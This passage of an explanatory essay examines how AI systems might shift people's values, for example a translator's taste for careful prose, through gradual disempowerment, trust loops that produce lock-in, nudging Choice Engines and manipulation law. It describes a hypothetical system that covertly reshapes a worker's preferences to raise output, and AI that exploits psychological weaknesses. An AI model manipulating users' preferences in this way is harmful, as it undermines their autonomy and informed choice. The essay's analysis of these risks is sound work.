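The mechanism that matters most for preferences is cultural. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats ideas, habits and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now they have needed human hosts, and those that badly harmed their hosts tended to disappear with them. This protection was never perfect, since many harmful ideologies have lasted for centuries. It would weaken further if AI systems could create, select and pass on ideas. Ideas might then spread because machines handle them easily. AI could also test variants quickly enough to find people's psychological weaknesses faster than societies learned to resist.

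Changes in one system could also weaken the others. If automation left people without wages, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which often have less reason to listen to their citizens.

People working with AI will compete with people working without it long before AI systems compete with people on their own. Sharma and colleagues point out that teams using AI could win on efficiency even if their output no longer reflected human values. This could happen in version A, where Mara still cares about rhythm. If she has no time to fix the machine's drafts, readers still see flat sentences. Young translators who learn from published work would then pick up a standard that Mara doesn't hold,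 even though the system hadn't changed anyone's preferences at the agency.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing scenarios in *Gradual Disempowerment* depend on a further failure, either AI systems not doing what people want or a few people ending up with most of the power. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Most people could still lose out badly, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI could be a great improvement if the AI reliably served people's interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

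Commenters on Davidson's post question how secure the owners would be. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and someone who lives entirely off her savings can't recover from losing them the way someone who can still earn a wage can. Owners might end up like the British king, who has almost no say in how the government spends the taxes it collects in his name. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

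The disagreement about culture bears more directly on preference shaping. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because they will be the audience. Davidson also expects those who consume harmful material to visibly do badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. One of the paper's authors replied that this takes consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely produces them, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make it. But owning shares in a media company gives a person little control over what it publishes, especially if the company has to compete for attention.

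Davidson's point about copying also depends on people being able to recognise who is flourishing. If they judge by income and output, Mara in version B looks successful. She is content, earns well and meets her targets. Her colleagues might reasonably copy her, and the copying that Davidson expects to correct the drift would then speed it up.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, which is a good reason not to treat the scenario as inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* goes further and argues that people would fight back. It argues that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised opposition, political conflict and people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. Expectations alone can change the outcome, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw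 their money and bring it down. Translators who expect AI to hollow out their craft might likewise organise before that happens.

This objection is strong where people can see what they are losing and still want it, as is mostly the case with wages, jobs and votes. It is weaker where people also stop wanting what they lose. Translators might organise in the first month of version B, but by the end of the year they could care much less about what they were losing.

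### What value lock-in means

The philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for an event that makes a single value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. The term also covers the state that follows. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity could survive and still suffer a catastrophe by becoming stuck in a bad future. People might hate that future but be unable to coordinate a way out, a small group might force it on everyone else, or most people might want it because they didn't realise how much better things could be.

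The production web, before its final step, resembles a future that people dislike but can't escape. A whole society of people like Mara in version B would be more like a future that people want, and it would be harder to notice because nobody would complain.

A locked-in value is one that people would find very hard to change even if they had good reason to. A value can last a long time without being locked in. For example, people may still oppose slavery in a thousand years because the reasons against it are still good.

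### When people and an AI system learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how a group could become locked into a false belief without anyone intending it. In a translation version of the model, 100 translators and one AI assistant all try to estimate how many readers notice rhythm. Each translator keeps getting small pieces of evidence of her own, such as comments from readers. She also consults the assistant, which has learned from what all the translators believe.

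Part of what the assistant tells Mara is therefore her own earlier opinion. She mistakes it for independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else, who make the same mistake. The translators end up counting the same evidence many times.

Two numbers describe trust in the model. λ₁ is the weight that the assistant gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. For N agents, of whom one is the AI, a full trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by:

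(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

According to the theorem, a loop of trust that amplifies old evidence will keep the group from ever settling on the truth, however much new evidence arrives. If the loop weakens old evidence instead, the group will eventually reach the truth. Both results hold with probability 1.

With 101 agents, N − 1 is 100, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed only 0.01. If the two weights are equal, each has to exceed 0.1, which is a low level of trust. At 0.2 each, the multiplier is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and the translators become certain of a wrong figure. At 0.05 each, the multiplier is 0.25, and they find the right one.

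The condition is easy to meet partly because this example holds λ₁ fixed however large the group is. If the assistant instead gave each of the 100 translators a hundredth of the weight, the multiplier would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems gain without learning from people, could pull a group back towards the truth. The theorem shows that a modest amount of trust can be enough for lock-in, but not that real chatbots have crossed the threshold.

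### Simulations and a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions, combined them and reported the result back. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert.

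On all four topics, opinions converged and became more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1, groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, opinions began in two opposed camps and averaged about 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The pattern held over eight runs. One model simulated every person, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, though in practice such evidence might correct a false belief.

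The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall faster after each update to a model trained on newer human data.

On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates they could test. Overall, the variety of value-related ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

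Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. People may have changed what they used the chatbot for, and two users who ask about the same moral question can still disagree about the answer. The data fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence that anyone's values changed, and even weaker evidence that such a change would be hard to reverse.

### Locked-in beliefs and locked-in values

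The theorem concerns beliefs about a fact, so it doesn't carry over directly to values. A good survey could find how many readers notice rhythm, but no survey could establish how much Mara should care about it. In the model, lock-in is bad because the group misses the truth, so a critic needs some other standard to call locked-in values bad.

Beliefs and values can also become fixed separately. A profession might know exactly how many readers notice rhythm in prose and still be unable to revive interest in it, because the training, the clients and the older colleagues are gone. Or it might still value good prose but hold a false belief about what readers notice.

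But a false belief can support a value. If Mara stopped caring because the assistant had convinced her that readers never notice, correcting the belief might bring her interest back, though perhaps not after ten years without practice. Locked-in beliefs may therefore be easier to correct than locked-in values, and correcting them early could prevent some values from becoming locked in.

Double counting can affect values too. Suppose a developer asks translators which of two drafts is better and treats their answers as independent evidence of quality. If the translators learned their taste from the developer's previous model, their answers partly repeat what they learned from it. The developer then mistakes this repetition for independent agreement, an error that a survey could not detect.

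### How shaped preferences could judge the next system

People judge new AI systems by what they want at the time. This gives premise 5 a more definite mechanism:

1. A system built for output changes what some people want.
2. Their ratings, edits, purchases and votes then express the changed preferences.
3. Developers train new systems on the ratings and edits, firms sell what people buy, and governments respond to votes.
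4. People therefore choose the next systems partly by standards that earlier systems produced.
5. If those standards favour more of the same, the older standards become rarer with each round and harder to recover.

At Mara's agency, the loop might take three years. In the first year, translators stop fixing rhythm. In the second year, the developer trains a new model on their edits, which contain almost no corrections for rhythm, and asks the translators to compare drafts. They prefer the plain, quick ones. In the third year, the staff vote on a new contract, and nobody proposes a slow queue because the recruits have never seen one and the other staff don't miss it.

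The first step has the least direct support, because no experiment described so far has tested a system built for output. A shift that fades within minutes wouldn't survive until the next round of training unless people used the system constantly. The use of ratings in training is much better established. Text that AI systems produce can also reach later models without anyone rating it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies imitated it after a few lines of prompting.

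The loop can also work without changing anyone's preferences. Translators who love rhythm may find the job unbearable and leave, while those who never cared about rhythm stay. The agency's ratings would then shift towards speed. A developer who looked only at the averages couldn't distinguish this from version B.

The claim that older standards become harder to recover is the least certain, because people's standards can also lead them to want change. Mara and readers might get bored with plain prose. A rival could then make money by selling careful translations, and competition would help to break the loop. Old novels remain in libraries and in training data, so anyone who wanted to revive an earlier style could learn from them. These forces make permanent lock-in less likely for a taste in prose than for a value that depends on large institutions, such as a short working week. A single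 firm can sell careful translations, but it may not be able to shorten its working week unless its rivals do too.

### Protecting present values could lock them in

The agency could try to prevent the loop by judging every new system by the standards its translators held before the first system arrived. But this would fix those standards, including their mistakes, just as reward lock-in fixes one person's preferences.

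The harm could be much greater for a whole society. Qiu and colleagues give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs that a whole population might come to share. Abolitionists could not have persuaded a society that had shielded its values from all influence while it accepted slavery. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. People who now want to protect that ideal from AI hold it only because nobody protected their ancestors' values so thoroughly.

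If AI systems are allowed to influence values without restriction, competition for output may determine which values survive, and people may come to endorse the result. But if society protects present values from all influence, it also locks them in, including any flaws they have.

A society could avoid both extremes by allowing some kinds of influence and blocking others. It would then need a standard for telling them apart, which would have to come from somebody's values. The agency would again have to choose between the earlier Mara's values and the later Mara's.

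## Liberal responses

Liberals put Mara's freedom first, so they think that she, rather than her employer or the state, should decide whether careful sentences are worth her time. This principle works well when somebody wants to overrule her, but it is harder to apply when an AI system has changed the values she would use to decide. Liberals disagree about what freedom requires in that case.

### Mill's two arguments for free choice

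In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord separates two arguments that the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting people choose for themselves. Mill's knowledge argument is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders, who must rely on general assumptions that may not fit the case. His exercise argument is that people develop judgement only by using it. Mill compared mental and moral powers to muscles, and thought that someone who merely follows custom gets no practice in working out what is best or in wanting it.

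An AI system that knows a person better than she knows herself threatens only the argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own interests best. Suppose Mara's system has years of records and can predict which jobs she will enjoy and which she will regret. She can no longer claim to be the best judge of which job to take. But if the system picks her jobs for ten years, she loses ten years of practice at choosing them, even if it picks well every time.

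The knowledge argument also partly holds, because some knowledge doesn't exist until someone makes a choice. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If Mara has never translated a poem, neither she nor the system has any record of how she responds to the work. The system might still guess well from what similar translators enjoyed, so the missing record reduces its advantage without removing it.

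### Sunstein's Choice Engines

A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option without removing the others or making them noticeably more expensive or difficult to choose. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let them leave by ticking a box. Nudges are often paternalistic, meaning they steer people for their own good. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler, thinks nudges can respect freedom because people can still choose otherwise.

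In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) applies this idea to "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people choose and that the law might authorise or require. A Choice Engine would supply missing information and correct for behavioural biases, which are predictable errors such as giving too little weight to the future. It would leave every option open and could adapt to people who care about different things.

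Personalisation could fix a problem with ordinary nudges. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control, the group they are mainly meant to help. People without that problem respond more strongly and dislike the labels. A Choice Engine could warn only those who would benefit. It might also detect that Mara lingers over the first page of every job and rushes the last, and suggest that she start with the hardest passage. If she wants to finish on time and can ignore the advice, she seems to have lost no freedom.

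Sunstein recognises that companies could use Choice Engines to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. In *Brave new world?* (2025), he adds that the engines might have biases of their own, including some that no human has. McCord is less worried about these problems than about engines that work well.

### How the standard can move while the options stay

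McCord distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is deciding for oneself what to want. Someone who accepts a Choice Engine's advice on buying a car may get a better car than she would have found alone. But if she never weighed comfort against price, the engine has also supplied the standard for judging the cars. Sunstein's test doesn't detect this influence, because every car is still on the list.

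McCord thinks deference to the engine reinforces itself. The better the engine performs, the more sensible it is to defer to it. As people defer more, they get less practice at deciding for themselves, so the engine's lead over them grows. Their later preferences also come partly from choices the engine guided, until its recommendations match preferences it helped to shape. At every stage their welfare appears to be rising. The habit of deferring also makes them easier to exploit if the engine's owner later changes its purpose.

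### Does all delegation erode judgement?

McCord cites three studies from 2025 as early evidence. In one, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower in exams without it. In another, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. In the third, people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own AI-assisted performance. The exam result is a good reason to worry about skills. But as McCord describes them, none of these studies tested the main claim, that people become worse at deciding what matters to them.

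Most people delegate many things without harm, and a good deal depends on what a tool takes over. Another Cosmos Institute essay, *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, describes four relations between tools and judgement, which could all arise in Mara's work:

- A tool augments her judgement if it searches a glossary while she decides on the word.
- It configures her choices if it arranges the queue so that some jobs are easier to take.
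- It simulates her judgement if it offers three finished drafts and she picks one.
- It replaces her judgement if it translates the text and sends it to the client.

Even replacement may reorganise a skill instead of destroying it. Pilots with an autopilot still know how to fly and spend more of their attention on supervision. Airlines make pilots keep practising, though, and Mara's employer might have no reason to make her translate unaided.

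People can also lose agency by refusing help. Koralus argues that modern life presents more decisions than anyone can think through, and that people who refuse AI help may have to compete with others who accept it. Someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat whatever is at the front, because she would probably make the same choice after thinking about it. Mara could hand over her invoices for a similar reason.

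McCord's argument is therefore much stronger against delegating decisions about what is worth doing than against delegating decisions about how to do it. In a craft, though, the two kinds of decision are hard to separate. Mara formed her idea of good prose partly by making thousands of small decisions about commas, and a system that made those decisions for her could also affect what she thought prose was for.

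### Who decides what counts as a bias?

A Choice Engine is supposed to recommend what people would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. McCord argues that in practice the engine would have to classify people's habits as biases or values.

Sometimes the person being nudged has already decided how he wants to act. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, imagines that he keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon at lunch, so the cafeteria owner puts the bacon below eye level. We don't need a theory of rationality to call his craving a lapse, because he would call it one himself. He keeps his sovereignty because he can still take the bacon, and he isn't alienated from what he does because he lives by his own commitments.

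Enoch thinks that a man who keeps kosher partly because of where the bacon was placed loses some autonomy, even though the nudge helps him keep his own commitment. He compares this to a skilled archer who hits the target by luck. To be fully autonomous, a person must live by her commitments because she has chosen to. Enoch leaves open when such a nudge is wrong, and for someone who badly wants help, the loss of autonomy may be well worth it.

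Mara's ten minutes on the rhythm of a sentence are harder to classify. In January she would call them craft, while her employer might call them a failure to manage time. If the engine applies the employer's view and steers her towards faster work, she may agree by December that she used to be irrational. Her agreement would then seem to show that the engine was right, although the engine helped to produce it. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's *On Liberalism*, makes a related point about governments. It argues that letting the state determine what is good for citizens conflicts with Sunstein's support for Mill's "experiments of living", in which people try out different ways of life.

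A defender of Choice Engines could propose letting each person set the standard. In January, Mara could tell her Choice Engine that time spent on rhythm never counts as a mistake. This would stop her employer from defining her biases. But she would also need to be free to revise the instruction, and by December she might delete it for the same reasons she stopped caring about rhythm.

### AI that asks questions

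Koralus agrees with Sunstein that people need help with complex decisions, but thinks AI should question them instead of steering them. One objection to personalised nudges is that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them. When everyone sees the same warning label, people can argue about whether it should be there, but if each person gets a different nudge, nobody knows what the others have seen. Nudges also depend on somebody's current understanding of the world. A default pension plan may suit today's markets but leave people less able to adapt when the markets change, because they never learned to think about pensions.

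Koralus's model for an AI system is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to convert them. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" (*erotetic* means "to do with questions"), a state in which a person would keep her judgement whatever further relevant questions she considered. The system might ask Mara whether patients notice rhythm in a hospital leaflet, and whether she would mind if the translator of her favourite novel had ignored it. She could answer either way, and the judgement would be hers even though the questions came from a machine.

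But questions can manipulate people too. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app asking customers whether they have seen today's most popular dish. Someone in a hurry may order it for fear of missing out, although its popularity wouldn't matter to her if she stopped to think. Similarly, Mara's employer could fill her screen with fair questions about speed but none about style. Koralus therefore requires the system itself to seek the truth, and to take its questions from communities of people who know the subject. For Mara, that community would be other translators, who would help less if the same system had already changed them too.

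There is little evidence so far that such a tutor would work. Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but a chatbot meant to weaken a belief is closer to an advocate than a tutor. A system that maximises output would also interrupt Mara with questions only if they made her faster.

The danger that Koralus and McCord describe may be smaller than they suggest. Koralus notes that, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, some researchers found no evidence that nudges work. If that is right, ordinary nudges threaten freedom less but are also less useful to Sunstein. The finding wouldn't show how well an AI system could steer people after years of learning about them.

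### Neutrality between ideas of the good life

Sunstein, McCord and Koralus mostly discuss how AI should help people choose. Political liberals, who follow the American philosopher John Rawls, ask what reasons a government may give for using its power. They want it to be neutral, justifying its laws in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever they think makes a life good. On this view, a government couldn't protect careful translation on the grounds that craftsmanship is a better way to live, because some reasonable citizens would disagree.

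Rawls thought that all citizens do share an interest in two "moral powers". One is the ability to form, pursue and revise an idea of the good life. The other is a sense of justice, which lets people cooperate fairly with others whose plans differ from their own. Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, uses these powers to sort three common complaints about AI in the workplace:

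| Complaint | Why political liberals can't accept it as it stands | How they can recast it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose autonomy | Some feel free in jobs that critics call controlled | Nobody should be forced into work that leaves her no meaningful choices |
| Workers are alienated | Some don't mind not knowing what their work is for | People need contact with others, and work they can make sense of, to form and revise their plans |
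| Employers dominate workers | Some would give up their say for higher pay | Workers need real alternatives, so that they can refuse such a deal |

Place thinks political liberals can accept the complaint about domination most easily, because being in another person's power violates equal status on almost any view of the good life. The complaint about autonomy needs more reworking before they can accept it. One food courier who took his orders from an app found the task dull but loved the changing city. The researcher who reported this called such workers' sense of freedom an illusion. Place replies that calling it an illusion assumes a particular ideal of autonomy, which the state has no right to impose on the courier.

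Place would protect workers' options without telling them which to take. The state would provide a secure minimum income, probably a basic income, so that people could afford to turn jobs down. It would give workers a right to contest algorithmic decisions and help workers who wanted to own a business together. It wouldn't require every workplace to be democratic, since some workers would prefer higher pay to attending meetings.

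A basic income would let Mara leave a job she hated, but it wouldn't create a job in which she could translate with care. Place says that a range of work should be available, including work that people don't find alienating. If competition had closed every slow queue, the state would have to decide which kinds of work to preserve, and it is unclear how it could do so without judging some more worthwhile than others.

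### When preferences are what changes

A neutral government normally takes people's preferences as given and tries to treat them fairly. Suppose 60 of the 100 translators at Mara's firm want a slow queue in January, but only 10 still want one in December, after a year with the system. A vote in either month would count everyone equally. But the system would largely have determined the December result, and a neutral government would have no grounds for preferring the January one.

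Place's reply to the critic of the food courier has the same weakness. If workers' own sense of freedom determines whether they have enough, an employer can meet the standard by changing how workers feel. Officials still shouldn't overrule contented couriers, but the couriers' contentment alone doesn't show that they have enough freedom.

A political liberal's best reply is that neutrality protects people's ability to revise their preferences as well as the preferences they already have. A government could require firms to show workers how their habits had changed under a system, or forbid secret attempts to change those habits. Neither rule implies that rhythm matters more than volume, and people who care about either rhythm or volume could accept both rules.

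This reply has a limit, because somebody has to decide how much of that ability people need. Mill admired people who constantly use their own judgement. Others would rather follow a religious tradition or a trusted adviser, and a neutral government can't treat their lives as second-rate. It can insist that they be able to reconsider, but not that they do so often. Political liberals can therefore accept only part of Mill's argument for exercising judgement, and McCord's complaint about people who gladly hand over their judgement goes further than neutrality allows.

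### Rules against manipulation

Liberals of all these kinds can support rules against manipulation. Sunstein has discussed the case for a legal right not to be manipulated, in the interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits some manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Its main ban on manipulation applied when four conditions were met:

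- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is likely to.

The Act that became law in 2024 kept these conditions in similar words. The messages in version C could meet the first three conditions, but a court might not count faster work and a lost taste for rhythm as significant harm, especially if Mara said she was happy.

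Franklin, Tomei and Gorman want the law to cover preferences as well as behaviour. A system might change someone's preferences now but affect her behaviour only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two. They also recommend widening the definition of subliminal techniques to include influence whose workings or effects a person is unlikely to notice. Mara, for example, might read every message in version C and still not know why the system had chosen that version for her.

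They don't require a person to have planned the manipulation either. On the definition they adopt, a system manipulates people if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. The software in version C could fit this definition even if no manager had planned the messages. The gradual drift in version B probably wouldn't, because nothing in the system aims to change Mara's tastes.

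The proposal might cover too much. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman define a preference as any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, so the proposal could cover much ordinary advertising. A court would also have to decide when a preference has been distorted rather than just changed. To do that, it would need some idea of what the person would otherwise have wanted, which is the same baseline problem that the bounded-influence rule had.

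Some developers have also written rules for their own models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

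The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a position close to Koralus's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines agency and risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may help her consider whether she would regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide as her actual decision.

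OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully behave this way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. If the rule on supporting people's choices is one of these defaults, a company that built Mara's system on an OpenAI model might be able to weaken it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would leave the quotas and scores set by Mara's employer in place.

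### Liberal verdicts on Mara

In version A, Mara works faster and still cares about careful sentences, so liberals have no complaint about her preferences. They would ask whether she could refuse the faster pace, contest her score and afford to leave. If she could, and she accepted the pace for better pay, a political liberal would respect the bargain.

Liberals would condemn version C almost unanimously. The system secretly changes what Mara wants in order to raise her employer's output, so not even a paternalist could defend it as an attempt to help her. She would have the same complaint if the messages had made her more careful. A liberal employer would stop the messages, or at least tell her what they were for and let her refuse them.

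Version D is acceptable in principle, because Mara asked the system to make her want volume. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's definition of an informed decision suggests that she should understand what she is asking for, have accurate information, be free from manipulation and know how the AI might already be influencing her. A year of scores makes the last two conditions doubtful. She should also be able to change her mind. Mill denied that people could validly sell themselves into slavery, since they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. Wanting to translate faster is nothing like slavery, but a liberal would still want the employer to stop if she asks, and to check from time to time whether she wants to continue, in case it no longer occurs to her to stop.

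Liberals are divided over version B, in which Mara gradually stops caring. There may be nothing wrong by Sunstein's test, since the slow way of working was always open to her and nobody deceived her. McCord would object that the system now sets the standard by which she judges her work. A political liberal would want to know whether she has had a fair chance to reconsider. If she hasn't, her employer should give her one, perhaps including some time without scores.

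The translator might look at her old translations, think it over and still prefer volume. Most liberals would then have no objection. Anyone who still believes she has lost something has to argue that caring about sentences is worth more than she now thinks.

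## Perfectionist responses

Perfectionists can make that argument because they don't think a good life depends on what a person wants. Mara's indifference to careful sentences therefore doesn't settle whether she is worse off without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) places Aristotle, Spinoza and Marx in this tradition, though they disagree about which things are good and why.

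### What perfectionists count as good

Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* describes the traditional form of perfectionism, which holds that human nature involves a set of capacities and that it is good for people to develop and exercise them. Aristotle thought that flourishing is an activity, and that people acquire virtues through practice, much as they acquire crafts. By this standard, Mara was living well in one respect during the ten minutes she spent on a sentence, regardless of what the client thought of the page.

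In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka distinguishes between narrow and broad perfectionism. Narrow perfectionism derives the good from human nature, in which Hurka gives rationality a central place. Broad perfectionism holds only that certain things are objectively good, such as knowledge, achievement and deep personal relations, which brings it close to objective-list theories of welfare. The narrow version can explain why these things are good, but it has to say which human capacities count, since being distinctively human is not enough to make something good. Bernard Williams gave the example of killing for fun. The broad version avoids this difficulty, but it has to defend its list without appealing to human nature.

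Martha Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things. It includes bodily health, imagination and thought, practical reason, friendship and play. Nussbaum wants governments to secure a minimum level of each, but people may decline to use them. Someone who fasts has the capability to be well nourished, while someone who is starving doesn't. Nussbaum considers herself a political liberal because she leaves this choice to individuals. But her list doesn't depend on what people say they want, so Mara can suffer a loss by its standard without feeling it. If Mara's ear for rhythm has faded, she has lost an ability even if the slow queue is still open.

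Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), made autonomy itself part of a good life, at least in societies that expect people to choose their own jobs and partners. It has three conditions:

- **Mental abilities:** a person must be able to form plans and carry them out.
- **Adequate options:** Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has food but can decide little except when to eat and when to scratch. He also imagines a woman on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so that she can never think about anything but escape. The man's choices are all trivial, and the woman's are all about survival.
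- **Independence:** nobody may coerce or manipulate her. Manipulation may leave all her options open, but it corrupts the way she forms her preferences.

The messages in version C therefore violate Mara's independence even if she can always choose the slow queue. Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when it is used to pursue good things, so offering Mara five more ways to work fast would add little.

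### What Mara may have lost

In version B, Mara no longer exercises a demanding skill of hearing and judgement. A perfectionist can call this a loss even if there was no manipulator, broken contract or hidden explanation. On this view, the colleague who never cared about rhythm has always lacked the same good.

The loss also depends on what Mara does instead. If she now puts the same attention into training apprentices, her life may contain as much achievement as before. If caring about rhythm was only fussiness, she has lost nothing. Aristotle saw virtue as a mean between extremes, and ten minutes on one sentence of a washing machine manual is probably too much. Perfectionists therefore have to judge the prose as well as Mara's psychology, and liberals would rather officials didn't make such judgments.

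The philosopher Avigail Ferdman describes the capacity to will as a "meta-capacity" because people need it to develop their other capacities. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they narrow the opportunities for practice and challenge. If Mara has stopped caring about rhythm but can still take up the cello and persist with it, she has lost one good among many. It would be far worse if a year of defaults had left her unable to persist with anything difficult.

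### Against maximising preferences

A system that perfectly satisfied people's current preferences would have nothing to correct in version B. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) rejects the principle behind such a system, that the right action is whatever best fulfils human preferences. He attributes this principle to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and suspects it is close to the default view among leading figures in AI. One objection is that the principle could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators enjoyed watching. Another is that preferences may rest on prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression, so ethics must also address what people should prefer.

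Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognises many values, treats the way decisions are made as important and gives people an active part in making them. Some of these values cannot be measured on a common scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no single profession is best for her. An optimising system would then have no single right answer to find, and she would have a good reason to choose for herself, because people develop their tastes and characters by choosing between good options.

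A defender of Russell can reply that preferences may cover how things happen as well as what happens. A system that maximised Mara's preferences in version A would let her write the sentences herself, because she wants to. But in version B she no longer wants to. Russell proposes that AI systems remain uncertain about what people value and treat human behaviour as their main evidence. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* objects that this is circular if earlier systems have shaped that behaviour. It adds that behaviour shows who people have been, while a developing person is partly trying to become someone else.

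### The argument from achievement

The perfectionist case against leaving everything to an efficient machine runs roughly as follows:

1. Part of a good life consists in doing difficult and worthwhile things through one's own skill.
2. Someone who receives the product without the doing doesn't receive this good, however fine the product is.
3. A system that supplies the product in place of her effort therefore takes the good away, unless she finds another worthwhile thing to do.

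Tasioulas supports the first two steps by imagining a government that puts a happiness drug into the water supply. Everyone would feel wonderful without having done anything. Drawing on Raz, Tasioulas holds that well-being consists largely in succeeding at valuable pursuits. A basic income is similarly limited as a remedy for lost jobs, because people receive it passively. Tasioulas would prefer AI to make work more challenging and less repetitive, unless most people could replace what they get from work with activities such as art, friendship or play.

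The argument is easier to accept for a poem that nobody needs than for important work that AI does better than people. Tasioulas thinks accuracy may be all that matters in cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who finds a tumour by eye has achieved something, but that is no reason to give her patient a less accurate diagnosis. The achievement belongs to the person who does the work, and other people's interests can easily outweigh its value.

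Tasioulas treats criminal sentencing differently. A robot judge might be less biased than a human one, but the defendant would lose the reciprocity between citizens that Tasioulas considers central to the rule of law. This objection concerns what the defendant is owed, so it would hold even if human judges found sentencing tedious and gained nothing from it.

A medical example from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, falls between these two. In June 2026 its Council on AI Ethics, a group of 19 scholars and practitioners, published its founding inquiry, The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026). The council cites a study in which evaluators rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of doctors' answers to the same questions. It compares machine-written sympathy to the plastic flowers that a large hospital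 might put in every room, an image it takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. ChatGPT's answer may be better for a patient who needs clear and gentle information, but it can't give her someone who cares what happens to her, though a rushed doctor may not either. Nancy Berlinger, who commented on a draft of the inquiry, similarly concedes in The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers* that people and institutions don't always show empathy.

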